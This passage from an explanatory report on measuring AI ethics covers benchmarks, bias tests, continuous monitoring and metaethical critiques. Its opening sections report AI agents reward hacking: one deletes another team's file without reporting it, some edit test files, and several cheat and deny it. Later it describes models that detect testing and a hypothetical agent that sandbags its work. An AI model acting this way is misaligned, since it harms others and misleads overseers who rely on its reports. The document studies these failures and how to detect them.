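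A second kind of conduct test measures cheating by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In this kind of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. This creates an ethical risk when people rely on work the agent only appeared to do, or when the shortcut harms someone else. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

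That test belongs to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that the security startup launched in December 2026. The cheating benchmark places each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The newest models differ widely:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
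|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures support the claim that a shared test can reveal improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older Opus 5. According to Faisal, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, well below the older model's score. That range is too wide to rank Opus 5.5 confidently against Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs and whose score is also uncertain.

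Very different agents can also have the same average score across scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first may be safe for a company that never assigns that type of task. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a buyer can look for such patterns. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

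The tracker also includes Gray Swan's tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative design tactics). Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. A model's rank varies by hazard. Google's newest models trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic on cheating but are among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

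A low cheating rate on one set of tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the evaluation, and reports cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. These results do not contradict each other, because both the tasks and the models differed.

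Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating in a given run. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files. The researchers tried to detect cheating with extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for edited files, and compared these methods with human review. The language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

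### Tests of unequal treatment

A test of harmful answers can judge each response separately, but detecting unequal treatment requires comparing several responses, which is one reason large suites can miss it. MLCommons excludes bias from AILuminate 1.0 because the test consists of single exchanges, and it considers bias a hazard that requires a longer context or repeated interactions. Gray Swan, however, lists bias among its risk areas. The justice part of ETHICS is about unequal treatment, but it tests whether a model recognises a bad reason for treating people differently, so a model could pass and still rank women lower than men.

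Paired cases directly test whether a model treats people differently. Hendrycks and colleagues found one such pair while analysing BERT-base's errors. The model gave a 55% probability of clear wrongdoing when the narrator advised "Lauren" to be sterilised, but 46% when the name was "Ruth". With a cut-off at 50%, changing the name reverses the verdict. The researchers could not explain the difference. A single pair cannot show which kinds of names the model treats worse, which is why the employer in the earlier example needed 500 pairs.

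The impact ratio applies an equally simple scoring rule to real applicants. In the first hiring round, the recruiters interviewed 20% of the men and 14% of the women, a ratio of 0.70. Suppose that 500 men and 400 women apply again in the next round, with similar qualifications. The tool is the same, but the employer has more vacancies, so the recruiters go further down the ranked list and interview 150 men and 96 women:

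- selection rate for men: 150/500 = 30%
- selection rate for women: 96/400 = 24%
- impact ratio: 0.24/0.30 = 0.80

This is exactly the limit of the four-fifths rule, so the employer passes. With one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.79 and the employer would fail.

The figure means that a woman's chance of an interview was four-fifths of a man's. It does not show that the tool has become fairer since the first round. If the recruiters had interviewed women at the same rate as men, they would have interviewed 80 women instead of 56 in the first round and 120 instead of 96 in the second, a shortfall of 24 both times. The ratio rose because the recruiters interviewed more people. If the rule had compared rejection rates, the second round would have looked better still. The recruiters turned down 70% of the men and 76% of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.92.

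Chance also affects the ratio. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around this 0.80 runs from about 0.64 to just under 1.00, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage to almost none. Small employers have fewer applicants, which makes their ratios even less certain. If 50 men and 50 women apply and the recruiters interview 15 men and 12 women, the ratio is again 0.80, but interviewing one fewer woman would lower it to 0.73.

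The ratio also doesn't show the cause. The tool might mark women down, the recruiters might pass over women whom the tool ranked highly, or the applicants might differ in relevant experience. The paired test can help because it changes only the name and doesn't involve the recruiters.

Supporters of measurement can accept all of this and still defend the rule. The employer knows the limit before hiring, and an outsider can check the result with four numbers. If the ratio is 0.70, the employer cannot easily decide afterwards that this was acceptable.

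### Leaked cases, saturated scores and poor documentation

Language models learn from internet text that may include the test cases. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers they reviewed relied on fixed datasets, and they warn that newer models may have trained on the widely available ones. Such a model could repeat the right answers without being able to judge a new case. Some researchers respond by generating new dilemmas during the test, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

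When a benchmark's prompts are secret, outsiders can no longer rerun the test or argue about individual cases, which were two of the main reasons for having a benchmark. As a compromise, MLCommons gives AILuminate 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test in each language. Critics can read the public half to see what kinds of cases the test contains. The split could also help to expose a leak, since a chatbot that does much better on the public prompts than on the hidden ones has probably seen the public ones in training or been tuned to them.

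Benchmarks also saturate, meaning they can no longer distinguish between good models once all of them are near the best possible score. OpenAI's models may be approaching this point on Gray Swan's cheating test, with scores of 0.8% and 1.1%. The usual remedy is a harder version, which Hendrycks and colleagues built for ETHICS from the start. They trained two small models on part of the data, tested them on the rest, repeated this with different splits, and put the cases with the largest errors into a "Hard Test" set. ALBERT-xxlarge averaged 71.0% on the regular test set and 47.9% on the hard one.

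A harder version can be harder for some models than for others, though. The two small models were relatives of BERT and RoBERTa, and BERT-base's commonsense score dropped from 86.5% to 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-3, which is built differently, dropped only from 73.3% to 66.0% and went from well behind RoBERTa-large to slightly ahead of it. Part of the difficulty was therefore specific to one family of models. New versions also make scores hard to compare over time, unless the builders run some older systems on both versions.

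The remaining complaint is about documentation. Dennis and colleagues find that existing benchmarks rarely specify which ability they target, such as judging an action or choosing one. They note that developers keep updating chatbots and their safety filters, so a published score may describe a system that no longer exists. They ask for version numbers, disclosure of how the tester configured the system, and measures of drift. AILuminate already meets part of this demand. MLCommons reports whether it tested a bare model or one with added safeguards, and lists Ministral 8B both with and without output moderation. It advises users to look up the grade for the configuration they use.

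Standard forms can help, but only if benchmark builders investigate the questions before answering them. ETHICS comes with a datasheet, a questionnaire about a dataset's origins and contents. Hendrycks and colleagues answered "Unknown" when asked whether the dataset has any errors, sources of noise or redundancies.

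## The case for continuous monitoring

The Brescia review and the paired test of the ranking tool both describe a system as it was when someone examined it. Supporters of continuous monitoring accept that such findings can be accurate, but point out that people may later use the system differently. For example, a month after a good result, recruiters who used to read forty applications might read only the first ten. Women could then lose interviews while the written report and the benchmark score stayed the same, and someone would have to measure the system in use to notice.

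In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions and that the same input can produce different outputs. They add that some models can detect when they are being tested. If such a model behaves better during tests, its benchmark scores will make it look safer than it is.

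Some evidence suggests that organisations rarely reassess ethical risk unless prompted. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute and described the usual ethical risk assessment as "done-once-and-forget". One interviewee said that whether a system worked in ten years was outside the team's control and "we shouldn't really care about it". Yet interviewees also expressed a strong desire for monitoring after deployment. The study is small and several years old, and most interviewees worked on research projects, so they may have had less reason to plan for upkeep than a company with paying customers.

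### Continuous auditing

Accountants faced a similar problem decades earlier, because an auditor who checks the books once a month finds an error only after the money has moved. In 1989 the accounting researchers Groomer and Murthy proposed building the checks into the database, an approach known as continuous auditing. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) applied the idea to AI in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*. They define continuous auditing of AI as "a (nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that continuously and automatically checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards.

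The definition of ethics-based auditing refers to "principles or norms", but Minkkinen and colleagues deliberately left principles out of their definition of continuous auditing. Software cannot check whether a ranking tool is fair until someone has defined fairness as a more specific standard, such as a maximum gap between selection rates. Choosing that standard is one of the hardest ethical decisions, and people have to make it before continuous auditing can start.

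Minkkinen and colleagues scored existing audit tools and frameworks on six criteria: real-time operation, regular repetition, data collection, automation, predetermined criteria and service to a legal requirement. Z-Inspection collected data, used predetermined criteria and served a legal requirement, but it was not automated, regularly repeated or in real time. Regular repetition was the rarest of the six, and few tools or frameworks were directly suitable for continuous auditing. The scores are based on published descriptions, so a high score does not show that a tool works.

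Continuous auditing is also somewhat less independent. It needs constant access to the system, so Minkkinen and colleagues expect it to suit a company's internal auditors better than outside ones. They also ask who audits the auditing software, since a complicated monitor could be as hard to understand as the system it checks. They propose keeping the monitor simple and transparent. A monthly count of interviews is simpler and more transparent than a second language model that grades the first one's answers.

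### What to log

The employer can only measure what it has recorded. For each application to the ranking tool, a useful log would contain:

- the date and the version of the tool, so that the employer can connect a change in results with an update;
- the score and the applicant's place in the list;
- whether a recruiter opened the application, and whether the applicant got an interview;
- the applicant's group, stored separately from the application so that recruiters cannot see it.

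With the second and third items, the employer can tell whether a gap comes from the tool or from the recruiters.

The applicant's group is the hardest item to collect, because privacy law restricts the use of some data needed to check for bias, such as ethnicity. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, explains that a new Article 4a broadens the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The employer still depends on applicants to disclose their group, and those who decline may differ from those who disclose it.

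Few developers seem to keep records of this kind. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 machine learning projects on GitHub. They counted 5,733 calls to software libraries for responsible AI, of which 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. Calls are a rough measure of effort, since one library may require many more of them than another. More tellingly, the developers usually logged a model's performance but not its fairness, privacy or explanation metrics. The researchers had chosen projects that showed some concern for responsible AI, so the average project probably records even less.

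### Which quantities to compute

The difference between two groups' selection rates is easy to monitor because it requires only the decisions. Other measures also require outcomes. For example, an employer might want to know whether women who would have done the job well were as likely to get an interview as men who would have. It cannot measure this directly because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

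The choice of metric can change whether a system is judged fair. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score should indicate the same risk for every group. More frequent measurement would not have settled this dispute, because the two sides were using different standards of fairness.

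Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, show what monitoring looks like once someone has chosen the quantities. Their pipeline, a chain of programs that trains, tests and releases a model, predicts heart disease and applies three limits:

| Quantity | Limit | Response if exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between men and women in the share predicted to have the disease | 0.05 | The pipeline blocks release |
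| Difference in error rates: the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates | 0.05 | The pipeline blocks release |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic over 30 days | 0.20 | The pipeline retrains the model |

The KS statistic measures how far a distribution has moved. Suppose 40% of patients had a risk score below 0.5 when the model was released, and 62% do now. The difference at that score is 0.22. The KS statistic is the largest such difference at any score, so it is at least 0.22, and the pipeline would retrain the model.

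On a dataset of 303 patients, the first version of the model had a gap of 0.31 between the sexes in predicted disease, so the fairness limit blocked its release. Giving some training examples more weight cut the gap to 0.04 and lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%. The fairness check took 41 seconds. The experiment shows that a company can enforce a fairness limit with little computing time.

### What justifies the limits

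Hossain and colleagues say they chose the limits by following earlier research on fairness and testing them in the pipeline, and they describe the limits as pragmatic design choices. The earlier research cannot have determined the numbers, because the paper cites the same two works for the looser limit of 0.10 on the gap in predictions used in the initial audit.

A smaller gap may not have been fairer in this case. The first model had a gap of 0.31 in predictions but none in error rates, so the gap must have come from a difference in how common the disease is among the men and women in the data. If that difference is real, closing the gap could mean missing the disease in some men or wrongly diagnosing it in some women. If doctors have been underdiagnosing women, closing it may be justified. The limit of 0.05 applies in both situations, and only someone who knows the medicine and where the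 data came from can tell them apart.

The dataset is also too small to test the 0.05 limit reliably. The release check uses a fifth of the data, about 61 patients. Even if half of them were women, one patient would change the women's rate by more than three percentage points, and the margin of error on the gap could be as large as 25 points either way. A measured gap of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that the true gap is below 0.05.

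A limit on overall drift can miss harm to a minority. Suppose women make up 20% of a system's users and an update changes all of their scores but none of the men's. The KS statistic for all users together cannot exceed 0.20, however large the change, so the pipeline would never retrain the model. To detect the change, the operator would have to calculate the statistic for each group separately.

The paper shows how a limit can loosen after release. It sets no numerical limit on group gaps in production, and one passage calls a production gap of 0.07 compliant, although the abstract says that these gaps stayed at or below 0.05. The evidence on drift comes from a 30-day simulation in which the drift statistic never exceeded 0.20, so it does not show how well automatic retraining works.

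### How many people a test needs

In the ranking tool's second hiring round, recruiters interviewed 30% of the men and 24% of the women. Suppose these are the true long-run rates and the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

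The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two selection rates are p₁ and p₂. The term in square brackets is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.3924, and the squared difference is 0.06² = 0.0036. With the first term unrounded, the result is about 856 people per group. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a month would need more than eight months to reach that sample size.

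The required number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Men's rate | Women's rate | People needed per group | Months at 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 118 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 20% | 291 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 24% | 856 | 8.6 |
| 30% | 27% | 3,551 | 35.5 |

Monthly monitoring can therefore catch a severe problem quickly, but it may take most of a year to detect a moderate one. An employer that tested each month's applicants separately would have only about a 16% chance per month of detecting the gap between 30% and 24%. Measuring more often doesn't improve detection unless it also adds data on more people.

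### False alarms and sequential tests

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the tool treats men and women alike, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With twelve independent monthly tests, the employer has a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A plain threshold can be worse. Suppose the employer acts whenever the women's impact ratio for the month falls below 0.80. With 100 applicants in each group and a true selection rate of 30% for both, the ratio would fall below that threshold by chance in about 15% of months, and at least once in about 86% of years. Managers who keep investigating a tool that is working properly may start to ignore the alerts.

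One remedy is to make each test stricter. With twelve tests, the employer could divide 5% by twelve and use a significance level of about 0.4% each time. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but makes real problems harder to detect. It also requires the employer to know in advance how many tests it will run.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a way to keep checking without this problem. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1 and considers applicants in pairs, one man and one woman. Before each result she chooses a stake, and afterwards her wealth changes as follows:

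new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (M − W)]

M is 1 if the man got an interview and 0 if he did not, and W is defined the same way for the woman. With a stake of 0.2, the bettor's wealth grows by 20% if only the man gets an interview, shrinks by 20% if only the woman does, and otherwise stays the same. When the tool and the recruiters treat the sexes alike, the gain and the loss are equally likely, so the bettor gains nothing on average. When they favour men, the bettor's wealth tends to grow.

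She stops and declares the system unfair once her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. If α is 5%, she stops at 20. In a fair game, someone who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, she could make money on average by stopping at 20, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit covers the whole period of monitoring, so the employer can check after every pair for years.

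The sceptic does not need to know in advance which group is at a disadvantage. In Chugg and colleagues' method, her stake starts at zero and a formula adjusts it after each result. The stake becomes positive if men have been doing better and negative if women have.

This method controls false alarms, but it still needs data. A sceptic who knew that the true rates were 30% and 24% would do best with a stake of about 0.15, and would typically need around 660 pairs to reach 20. At 100 pairs a month, that would take between six and seven months, or longer if the sceptic had to learn the right stake.

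Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with conventional ones on credit, census and health insurance data. Conventional tests repeated without correction raised far too many false alarms, and corrected versions were usually slower than the betting test to detect unfairness. The team also simulated drift by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test still detected the change and kept its false alarm rate within the limit, while even the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded it. However, the betting test may miss a gap that opens and later closes.

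The method also works for an employer that may want to tolerate small gaps. The sceptic divides her money between two games, one betting that men are ahead by more than the tolerated amount and the other that women are. Detection then takes longer. The main term in Chugg and colleagues' formula for the expected waiting time is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the true gap and the tolerated one. With a true gap of 0.06 and a tolerance of 0.05, the distance is 0.01 instead of 0.06, so this term is 36 times as large. A small employer could monitor for decades without learning whether it was just over such a limit.

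*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to language models, again using a bettor's wealth to measure the evidence. This makes it possible to monitor a chatbot for changes in behavior even where there are no groups to compare.

### Who receives the alert and what they can stop

An alert has no effect unless someone has the authority to respond. In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) proposes that when the gap between groups exceeds a set limit, the software should either escalate the problem or return to an earlier version of the system. A governance body would keep final authority over decisions with serious consequences. The system would also pass individual cases to a person when it is too uncertain about them. The design is mostly theoretical, and adopters have to set the limits themselves.

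For the ranking tool, responses range from reading a sample of applications to suspending the tool. A monthly figure that is often wrong is enough to justify reading a sample, but suspension needs stronger evidence, such as a sequential test that has reached its stopping point. Suspension also has a downside for applicants, because recruiters would then have to rank the applications themselves and might be no fairer than the tool.

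Each response works only for certain causes. Returning to the previous version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the employer has started hiring for different jobs. Automatic retraining, as in the heart disease pipeline, could make the problem worse. If the ranking tool learned from recent interviews and recruiters had been passing over women, the new version would learn to do the same. Vadlamani and colleagues add that retraining a whole model is too slow for many problems in deployed systems, which need correcting quickly.

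### What the logs miss

The ranking tool's log doesn't record which applicants are carers, so analysing the log can't reveal that the tool ranks them near the bottom. Someone might discover this by reading a random sample of low-ranked applications. Sampling works for chatbots too, if the company protects users' privacy, but it can easily miss rare problems. If reviewers read 300 random conversations and find nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 1%.

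Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but their number is a poor measure of harm. Rejected applicants who don't know that software ranked their applications are unlikely to complain about the software. If the employer starts telling applicants about the tool, complaints may rise even if nothing else changes. Incident reports, in which staff or users describe a particular failure, have the same weakness, but they include details that a selection rate can't show, such as what the person was trying to do and what happened to them afterwards.

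In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. These figures indicate how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not how often its answers harmed them.

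OpenAI warned that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. Suppose a detector finds every user with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag about 100, so the measured rate would be 0.17% instead of 0.07%. A change in the detector could therefore be mistaken for a change in how many users show these signs.

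A monitor can also miss a problem because the behaviour looks ordinary. Suppose an AI agent that writes software does worse work on one kind of project without disclosing it, for instance by abandoning solutions that work. A single poor attempt can look like an honest failure, so the monitor may not raise an alert. The company could expose the pattern by giving the agent matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and comparing the results. Monitoring for this risk therefore needs planned comparisons as well as logs.

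### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, to monitor them. Under Article 72, providers must collect, document and analyse relevant data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime, as Standard Intelligence's *Post-market monitoring* explains. The aim is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

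The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to those uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated reason for the first delay was that technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes, but as of December 2026 they cannot yet enforce the high-risk obligations.

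Providers also still lack official guidance on monitoring plans. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it, along with a template. If the Commission publishes at the deadline, providers of recruitment tools will have three months to use the guidance and template before the obligations apply.

The duty to monitor falls on the provider, but the deployer often holds the most important records. The company that makes the ranking tool knows how it scored each applicant, while the employer knows who got an interview. Article 72 allows for this by including data from deployers. Pooling data across employers would also ease the data shortage. Ten employers with 100 applicants per group a month could together reach the 856 needed per group in one month, although the combined figure might hide a serious problem at one of them.

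In the United States, NIST has so far described the field without setting requirements for it. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
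- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality;
- security: whether it is safe from attacks and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

Ethical risk can appear in several of these categories. Unequal selection rates may be a compliance problem, while the Brescia radiologists' possible overreliance on BS-Net's score concerns human factors. The last category is the hardest to quantify, and Rao and colleagues list how to choose metrics for benefits to people among the unsolved problems. They also leave open who should do the monitoring, how often, and how much of it software can do without a person checking the results.

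## Can an ethical property be scored?

Benchmarks and continuous monitoring both require turning an ethical property into a number. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can do this for ethics as a whole. In their view, no benchmark could show that a system is ethical, or that one system is more ethical than another. They published a revised version in *AI and Ethics* in 2025.

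### The missing ground truth

The argument comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether they can be true. It runs as follows:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare with the system's answers.
2. In an ethics benchmark, the correct answers would have to be moral facts. Anyone who builds one therefore assumes moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever people think of them, and also assumes that people can find out which are true.
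3. Philosophers disagree about moral realism, so the builders may not take it for granted.
4. The usual substitutes for moral facts, which are dilemmas and opinion surveys, do not supply correct answers either.
5. A high score therefore does not show that a system is ethical.

Two views that reject moral realism would leave a benchmark builder with no moral facts to put in the answer key. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude, so it is neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that all such claims are false because there are no objective values.

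The best-known dilemma is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian, who counts only the consequences, would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because that uses a person as a mere means. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) explains that philosophers compare such cases to find out which moral differences people respond to. A dilemma with an obvious answer would not serve this purpose. Philippa Foot devised the original case while writing about abortion, and trolleys were useful because readers had fewer fixed opinions about them.

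Survey data have a different weakness. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game, people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. Some of the experiment's creators proposed using the responses to automate such decisions. LaCroix and Luccioni object that this derives what a car ought to do from what people say they would prefer. If a carmaker advertised its car as more ethical than a competitor's because it scored well against the responses, the score would show only that the car's choices match the average respondent's.

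In the journal version, LaCroix and Luccioni also answer the objection that a benchmark may not need moral facts, since software can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns do not exist. They reply that the pictures are real and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. They concede that someone could perhaps benchmark social conventions, but conventions vary between groups, and builders of ethics benchmarks usually claim to measure something more objective.

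If philosophers disagree about moral realism, benchmark builders have not shown that their answer key is correct, but it does not follow that a correct one is impossible. Views other than realism also allow for correct answers. Constructivists, for instance, hold that moral truths exist but depend on what people would agree to under suitable conditions.

LaCroix and Luccioni make a separate argument that applies if realism is true. They argue that no dataset can cover every rare situation, and that a system can do serious harm when it meets one it wasn't prepared for. But tests for road safety or medical diagnosis can't cover every rare situation either. This limits how much anyone can infer from a good score, though it doesn't make the test worthless.

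### Asking whose values

LaCroix and Luccioni would ask how well a system is aligned with certain values, rather than whether it is ethical. Because values differ between people, anyone who claims that a system is aligned has to say which values they mean and whose. LaCroix and Luccioni describe alignment as a problem of delegation. A person or organisation hands a task to an AI system, and problems can arise if the system's objective differs from what the person or organisation wants, or if one side has information that the other lacks.

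It matters whose values a system follows. A tool that ranks job applicants could do exactly what the employer wants, such as favour people who are likely to accept low pay, and still serve the applicants badly. LaCroix and Luccioni suspect that commercial values often prevail by default. They cite an analysis of 100 highly cited machine learning papers. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, and 79% of the papers had authors with corporate ties.

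This proposal makes claims about AI systems more honest, but someone still has to decide whose values should count, and LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that AI researchers tend to neglect that decision. Siding with the majority is not neutral. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' judgements of real-life dilemmas with people's. The models agreed with people when people mostly agreed with each other, but failed to reflect the range of opinion when people disagreed. They also drew on a narrower set of values than people did. Hendrycks and colleagues would have missed this pattern with ETHICS, because they removed most cases on which their labellers disagreed.

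### Narrow properties and stated standards

The argument about ground truth is much weaker against narrow properties. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a diagnostic tool misses more cancers in women than in men. It can check the tool's output against diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Moral realists and error theorists could agree on the difference in error rates, and might disagree only about whether it is unfair or how large a difference to allow.

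A test can measure how well a system meets a stated standard without settling whether the standard is right. For example, MLCommons grades chatbots against its own written rules on harmful answers. A reader who thinks those rules are too strict can still accept that one chatbot breaks them less often than another.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, define two tasks for which this kind of test makes sense. In the moral value problem, a model must predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that a population π would give on a question q. In the moral norm problem, it receives a question and a moral theory and must produce a judgement together with a valid derivation from the theory's principles. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. For example, a model that correctly applies a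 simple utilitarian theory to the footbridge case will recommend pushing, which most people reject.

Both tasks have correct answers in principle, but most of the answers to the norm problem have not been written yet. Kierans and colleagues found no shared dataset that sets out what each moral theory prescribes and how its principles apply. Each research team writes its own rules, so a model could do well on one team's version of utilitarianism and badly on another's, and nobody could explain the difference.

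Researchers also confuse the two tasks. The *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, an example given by Kierans and colleagues, defines moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles, but scores it with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, such as harm and fairness. Caring about harm does not determine what to do, since a utilitarian and a Kantian may both care about it and still disagree about whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five.

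Expert review also requires choosing a standard. LaCroix and Luccioni say that ethics guidelines, like benchmarks, presuppose a metaethical stance, because their writers turn particular people's values into general moral rules. A Z-Inspection team that maps its findings to the European guidelines therefore makes the kind of assumption they criticise in benchmark builders. The team can at least record a disagreement without resolving it, as the experts on the skin lesion tool did. Benchmark builders could do something similar by keeping contested cases and reporting how many people took each side.

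### Whether a measure captures the property

A stated standard is not enough if the measure tracks something else. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) analyse this problem using construct validity, a concept from the social sciences. A construct is something researchers cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and must infer from things they can observe, such as income. The inference rests on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach trace many unfair outcomes to ones that nobody had tested.

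One example comes from US healthcare programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Software chose the patients by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Of the patients whom one such model identified, only 18% were Black. A benchmark of how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed this problem, because the mistake was using cost to measure need.

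Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The table applies them to the ranking tool's impact ratio.

| Aspect | Question | Example for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A large swing between two months with similar applicants would look wrong |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover all relevant parts of the property? | The ratio leaves out carers and whether applicants get an explanation |
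| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same property? | The employer can compare the ratio with the paired test |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | The ratio can rise merely because there are more vacancies |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it does not include? | A low ratio should go with fewer women among the people hired |
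| Hypothesis validity | Does it support substantive hypotheses about the property? | If recruiters are biased against women, hiding names should raise the ratio |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | An employer might interview women it has no intention of hiring |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. They agree with LaCroix and Luccioni that people understand fairness in conflicting ways, but they conclude, more permissively, that researchers may measure a contested idea if they say which understanding of it they have chosen. Benchmark builders often neglect this work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). About half of the benchmark papers discussed validity, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

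### What ETHICS and other benchmarks measure

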